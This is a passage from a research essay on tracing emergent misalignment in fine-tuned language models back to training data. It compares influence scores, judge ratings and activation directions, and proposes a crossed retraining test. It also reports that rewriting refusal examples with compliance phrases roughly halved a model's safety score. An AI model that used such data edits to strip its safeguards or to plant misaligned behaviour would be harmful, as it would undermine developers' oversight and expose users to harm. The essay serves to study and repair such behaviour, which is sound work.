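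Two simpler rankings, one by training loss and one by length, did no better, giving at most a weak signal on career, automotive or educational advice. Both were plausible alternatives to an influence score, because a high-loss example produces a large update and a long one contributes more tokens. If either had matched EK-FAC, the elaborate query would have been unnecessary.

A language model's ratings of five properties, such as wrongness and overconfidence, were also a weaker guide than influence. But Paulo and colleagues tested each property separately, and they acknowledge that some combination might matter.

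How far WildGuard falls behind the influence rankings depends on the test. When Paulo and colleagues trained separate models on each tenth of the ranked data, misalignment also rose along WildGuard's ranking, mostly at a somewhat gentler slope than along the influence rankings. So WildGuard's ratings do contain information about which bad advice is worse. Removing a fifth of the data may show no visible effect for a weak ranking, because the remaining four fifths can still produce the behavior. A comparison of measurement functions could use both tests, since removal separates strong rankings from weak ones more sharply and training on tenths shows whether a weak ranking is any better than chance.

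These comparisons favor influence scores over reading the text, but the influence ranking used the same judge and mostly the same questions that Paulo and colleagues used to grade the retrained models, while WildGuard used neither. WildGuard was also never calibrated for grading bad career advice, and Paulo and colleagues think better baselines for harmfulness may exist.

### Behaviors that filtering doesn't remove

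A ranking can also fail a removal test because no particular documents are responsible for the behavior. Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviors that OLMo 3 7B showed after ordinary fine-tuning, including bold formatting, giving both sides of an argument, politically liberal answers and refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned a version of the model on about 25,000 documents, ranked the documents for each behavior by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Removing the top-ranked documents clearly beat removing random ones only for refusal.

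About 0.2% of the documents contained a variation of the phrase "your feelings are valid." Surprisingly, removing 10% of the data, chosen to target the behavior, did not make the model use the phrase any less. For bold formatting, Rosser and Lee deleted the bold markers from all the training documents instead of ranking documents for removal. The retrained model used bold as often as before.

They suspect that the original model already had these habits as part of an assistant-like character, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings the character out. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, most of the behaviors still appeared, but refusal did not increase. The model began refusing again when they added back the quarter of the documents that a ranking had tied most closely to refusal. Refusal therefore depended on particular documents in a way that the other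 habits did not.

No choice of φ could have produced a successful ranking for bold formatting in this experiment. A failed removal test is evidence against a measurement function only if some other intervention shows that removing data can change the behavior. Rosser and Lee's mixture met this condition, because removing the bad half eliminated the misalignment.

Data that contains only bad advice is a harder case. A random 5% of the career advice misaligned Paulo and colleagues' model as much as the full set did, similar to how coding problems alone brought out assistant habits. But the 5% ranked lowest for influence had much less effect, so the choice of examples matters. Emergent misalignment seems to fall between refusal and bold formatting in how much it depends on particular examples, so a modest effect from removing 20% of the data is about what we should expect.

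In one of Rosser and Lee's experiments, removing the documents that a probe had linked to ethical frameworks reduced the model's references to such frameworks. But that fine-tuning run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, and its scores on all the other behaviors resembled those of the original model. Anyone who had measured only the target behavior would have credited the probe with finding the responsible documents.

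### Rewriting answers instead of removing them

Removal is only one way to use a ranking. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether examples with high influence scores are poor targets or whether removal is a poor way to act on them. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For φ they used the average log-probability of 300 short abstaining replies written by another language model. For each of four open models, they ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and took the 1,600 with the highest influence and the 1,600 with the lowest.

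They then retrained after deleting a chosen group of examples, doubling its weight, or replacing its answers but keeping its prompts. Deletion and doubling did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Changing the size of the group or the strength of the weighting did not fix this.

Rewriting worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the answers with abstaining ones, the models declined more of the unanswerable test questions.

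| Model | No change | 1,600 random answers rewritten | Highest influence rewritten | Lowest influence rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

So the ranking contained useful information that deletion had not revealed. But rewriting examples from either end of the ranking worked, and in three of the four models, rewriting the examples predicted to reduce abstention worked better. That makes sense if the ranking mainly picked out prompts about unanswerable questions. One high-influence prompt is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original answer is a refusal. A low-influence prompt is a request to compare two pieces of music "or not something you know", and the original answer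 is a bluff. Training on an abstaining answer to either prompt teaches the model to abstain.

Rewriting therefore tests where a new lesson would have the most effect, not which old lessons caused the behavior. Luo and colleagues say that rewriting is not a larger version of the small change in an example's weight whose effect an influence score predicts. A developer who wants to repair a misaligned model could reasonably judge rankings by rewriting, for example by replacing the top-ranked fifth of the bad career advice with good advice and comparing the result with replacing a random fifth. To find out what made the model misaligned, the developer has to remove the original examples instead.

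The advantage over random choice was also smaller for safety. Luo and colleagues used a log-probability query to find examples that affect refusal in OLMo2-7B, then replaced the answers in those examples with stock phrases of compliance. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 when they replaced answers in the high-influence examples and to 0.63 when they did so in random ones. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, it fell from 0.79 to 0.33 and 0.35, respectively, so the ranking made little difference there.

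Their comparison of selection methods on OLMo2-1B bears more directly on the choice of φ. They rewrote the examples chosen by nine methods, including EK-FAC, cosine similarity, gradient size, training loss and projection onto an unanswerability direction. Rewriting the examples EK-FAC chose had the largest and most lasting effects, and most of the other methods were much closer to random choice. The projection did well when the new answers encouraged the model to answer everything but poorly when they encouraged abstention, probably because many of the examples it chose already abstained and rewriting them changed little. Which method worked best therefore depended partly on the intervention. These results also can't show how a log-probability compares with a direction as φ, because the projection used no influence estimate.

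### Errors in the influence estimate

A ranking can fail because the influence score is a poor estimate, even if φ is a good measurement. A worse measurement can therefore produce a better ranking if its influence is estimated more accurately.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured this kind of error for methods that follow an example's effect through each step of training. They removed one example from one training step, replayed the rest of the same run, and took the change in loss on a test example as the true effect. Replaying the same run avoids the random differences between runs that make ordinary leave-one-out retraining noisy. In all the comparisons φ was this loss, so any disagreement with the true effect came from the estimate.

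The largest correctable error came from the optimizer. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, in which each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. Developers usually train with AdamW, which carries over part of earlier updates and rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version that accounts for AdamW, and it raised the rank correlation between estimated and true influence in every setting they tried.

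| Model and training text | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error came mostly from treating the effect of a small change as linear. It grew with the learning rate, because larger steps move further from the point where the approximation holds, and with the number of remaining training steps, because errors accumulate. Even the corrected method was unreliable on Llama at the highest learning rate.

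These figures don't carry over directly to EK-FAC, which works from the final model, and Deng and colleagues tested nothing larger than one billion parameters. But the EK-FAC formula has no term for the optimizer either, and if its errors are of similar size, they could explain much of the disagreement between measurement functions. If the true rankings under two functions were identical, and each estimate correlated with the truth at 0.65 with independent errors, the two estimates would correlate at only about 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42. Kowal and colleagues found correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 between scores from a log-probability and scores from a direction. Both sets of scores used the same training gradients and the same curvature, so their errors were probably not independent, which would raise the expected correlation above 0.42. Still, a low correlation between estimates is weak evidence that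 the measurements themselves disagree.

The replay method could settle this. A researcher could replay one fine-tuning run a few hundred times, each time leaving a different example out of one step, and record the change in the log-probability of fixed answers and in the activation along a fixed direction. Neither quantity requires sampling new answers, so small changes would be measurable. The correlation between the two sets of true effects would show how much the measurements disagree, and comparing each set with its EK-FAC estimates would show how accurate those estimates are for that φ. For the judge's score, the researcher could keep a fixed sample of graded answers and recompute each answer's probability under the model after each replay.

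### Grading a ranking on its own terms

Filter-and-retrain tests are the obvious way to compare rankings because they avoid the problem of labels and include the effects of estimation error. But they require choosing a measurement again, this time for misalignment in the retrained models. If that measurement resembles the φ behind one of the rankings, that ranking has an advantage.

The three main comparisons on emergent misalignment have had three different winners, and each winner shared something with the grader.

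| Study | Ranking that did best | What graded the retrained models | What they had in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, all bad advice | Influence on a judge's score | The judge's misalignment rate | The judge and the questions |
| Kowal and colleagues, half bad data | In most tests of "evil", influence on an "evil" direction | A judge's "evil" score | The description of the trait |
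| Rosser and Lee, half bad data | A language model reading each example | A language model's judgment of the answers | A language model's view of what is misaligned |

This doesn't show that the grader caused the results. In Rosser and Lee's tests of ordinary behaviors, the language model that ranked the documents used the same rubric as the model that graded the answers, yet removing documents by its ranking worked no better than removing them at random, except on refusal. Kowal and colleagues' comparison is also fairer than it looks in the table, because the judge picked the query answers for both the log-probability and the direction. The direction's only extra advantage was that the judge also helped extract it.

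Some studies use held-out prompts and a second judge, which removes part of the advantage a ranking has when it is graded by the type of measurement that produced it. But a judge-based ranking is still graded by a judge. To remove the advantage entirely, a test has to grade every ranking by other types of measurement.

### A crossed test

Paulo and colleagues' set of 5,900 examples of bad career advice would suit such a test, because removing a fifth of the examples is known to change the misalignment rate. The test would compare six rankings.

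- Influence on the log-probability of misaligned answers.
- Influence on a judge's score of sampled answers.
- Influence on the activation along a misalignment direction.
- A content judge, meaning a language model that reads each training example and rates how harmful it is.
- Gradient size, which ignores the behavior entirely and did surprisingly well in Nautiyal's test with a planted word.
- Random order.

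The three influence rankings should use the same fine-tuned model, the same questions and the same EK-FAC approximation, so that they differ only in φ. For each ranking, the researcher removes the top 20% and retrains twelve times, using the same twelve combinations of initialization and data order for every ranking. For the random ranking, each of the twelve runs should remove a different random fifth, because a single draw could be lucky. This makes 72 runs of about 295 training steps each, which together take about as much compute as 58 runs on the full dataset.

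The queries would use 22 of the 44 standard questions and the grading would use the other 22. Each of the 72 models then receives three grades:

- the average log-probability per token of a fixed set of misaligned answers, minus that of aligned answers to the same questions;
- the misalignment rate among 20 new answers to each question, scored by a judge that had no part in building the queries;
- the average activation along the direction, computed on a fixed set of answers.

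The grades have different units, so comparing them requires a common scale. One option is to set the average of the random-removal models to 0 and the original model, before any fine-tuning, to 100. A score of 10 then means that removing the chosen examples undid 10% of the misalignment that remained after random removal. On this scale, Paulo and colleagues' drop from 45% to 40% on the judge's grade would score about 12.

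The table below shows one possible outcome, with invented numbers.

| Ranking | Log-probability grade | Judge's grade | Direction grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge's score | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Direction | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Content judge | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Gradient size | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here every influence ranking does best on its own measure and little better than the content judge on the others. These results show that the influence estimates work, because each ranking found the examples that move the number it was designed to trace, and retraining moved that number as predicted. They give no reason to prefer one φ. They would also mean that the three numbers respond to partly different examples, so no single set could be called "the examples that caused the misalignment." The researcher would have to choose a φ based on what matters in practice.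 For most developers that is what the model writes to users, and the judge's grade is the closest of the three to that.

If removing the examples ranked as most influential on the log-probability of misaligned answers doesn't lower that log-probability more than random removal does, the influence estimate is wrong or too noisy. This result doesn't show whether log-probability is a good stand-in for misalignment. Existing studies that grade a log-probability ranking only with a judge can't distinguish a bad influence estimate from a bad stand-in.

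The log-probability, the direction and the judge's score each produce an influence ranking, and any two of these rankings can be graded with the third measurement, which favors neither. For example, the judge's score can decide between the rankings from the log-probability and the direction. This works only if the measurements are independent, so the same judge shouldn't choose the texts for extracting the direction, pick the misaligned answers for the log-probability query and score the sampled answers.

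If the direction ranking scored highest in all three columns, even beating the log-probability ranking on log-probability, that would be strong evidence that its top examples drive something the three measurements share. A developer could then use the ranking without settling which measurement is right. The result would not prove that the direction is the truest definition of misalignment, because the direction might have a less noisy gradient than a judge's score estimated from ten answers per question. In that case, the same influence estimate would produce a better ranking from the direction. Repeating the comparison with cosine similarity in place of EK-FAC would show whether the direction's advantage depends on the influence estimate.

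A ranking could also win on all three by removing the examples that most strongly teach the narrow lesson, bad career advice. Grading each model on held-out career questions would show whether a ranking reduced the broad misbehavior more than the narrow one, and it requires no further training. If gradient size also won on all three, the rankings would probably be selecting the examples that produce the largest updates, whatever φ they used. If the content judge won, reading the examples would work at least as well as tracing their influence, which on this dataset would contradict the results with WildGuard and the five rated properties.

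Twelve runs per ranking are enough to detect only large differences. If 45% of answers are misaligned, sampling 440 answers gives a standard error of about 2.4 points for one model, 0.7 for an average of twelve, and 1.0 for the difference between two such averages. Variation between training runs adds to these errors, though using the same initializations for every ranking should cancel some of it. A 5-point drop would be distinguishable from the effect of random removal, but a ranking that lowered the rate by 5 points would not be distinguishable from one that lowered it by 4. Removing the bottom fifth as well would help, because in Paulo and colleagues' experiment this changed the rate by almost 10 points, about twice as much as removing the top. It would take another 60 runs, with none needed for the random ranking because its top and bottom fifths are both random samples.
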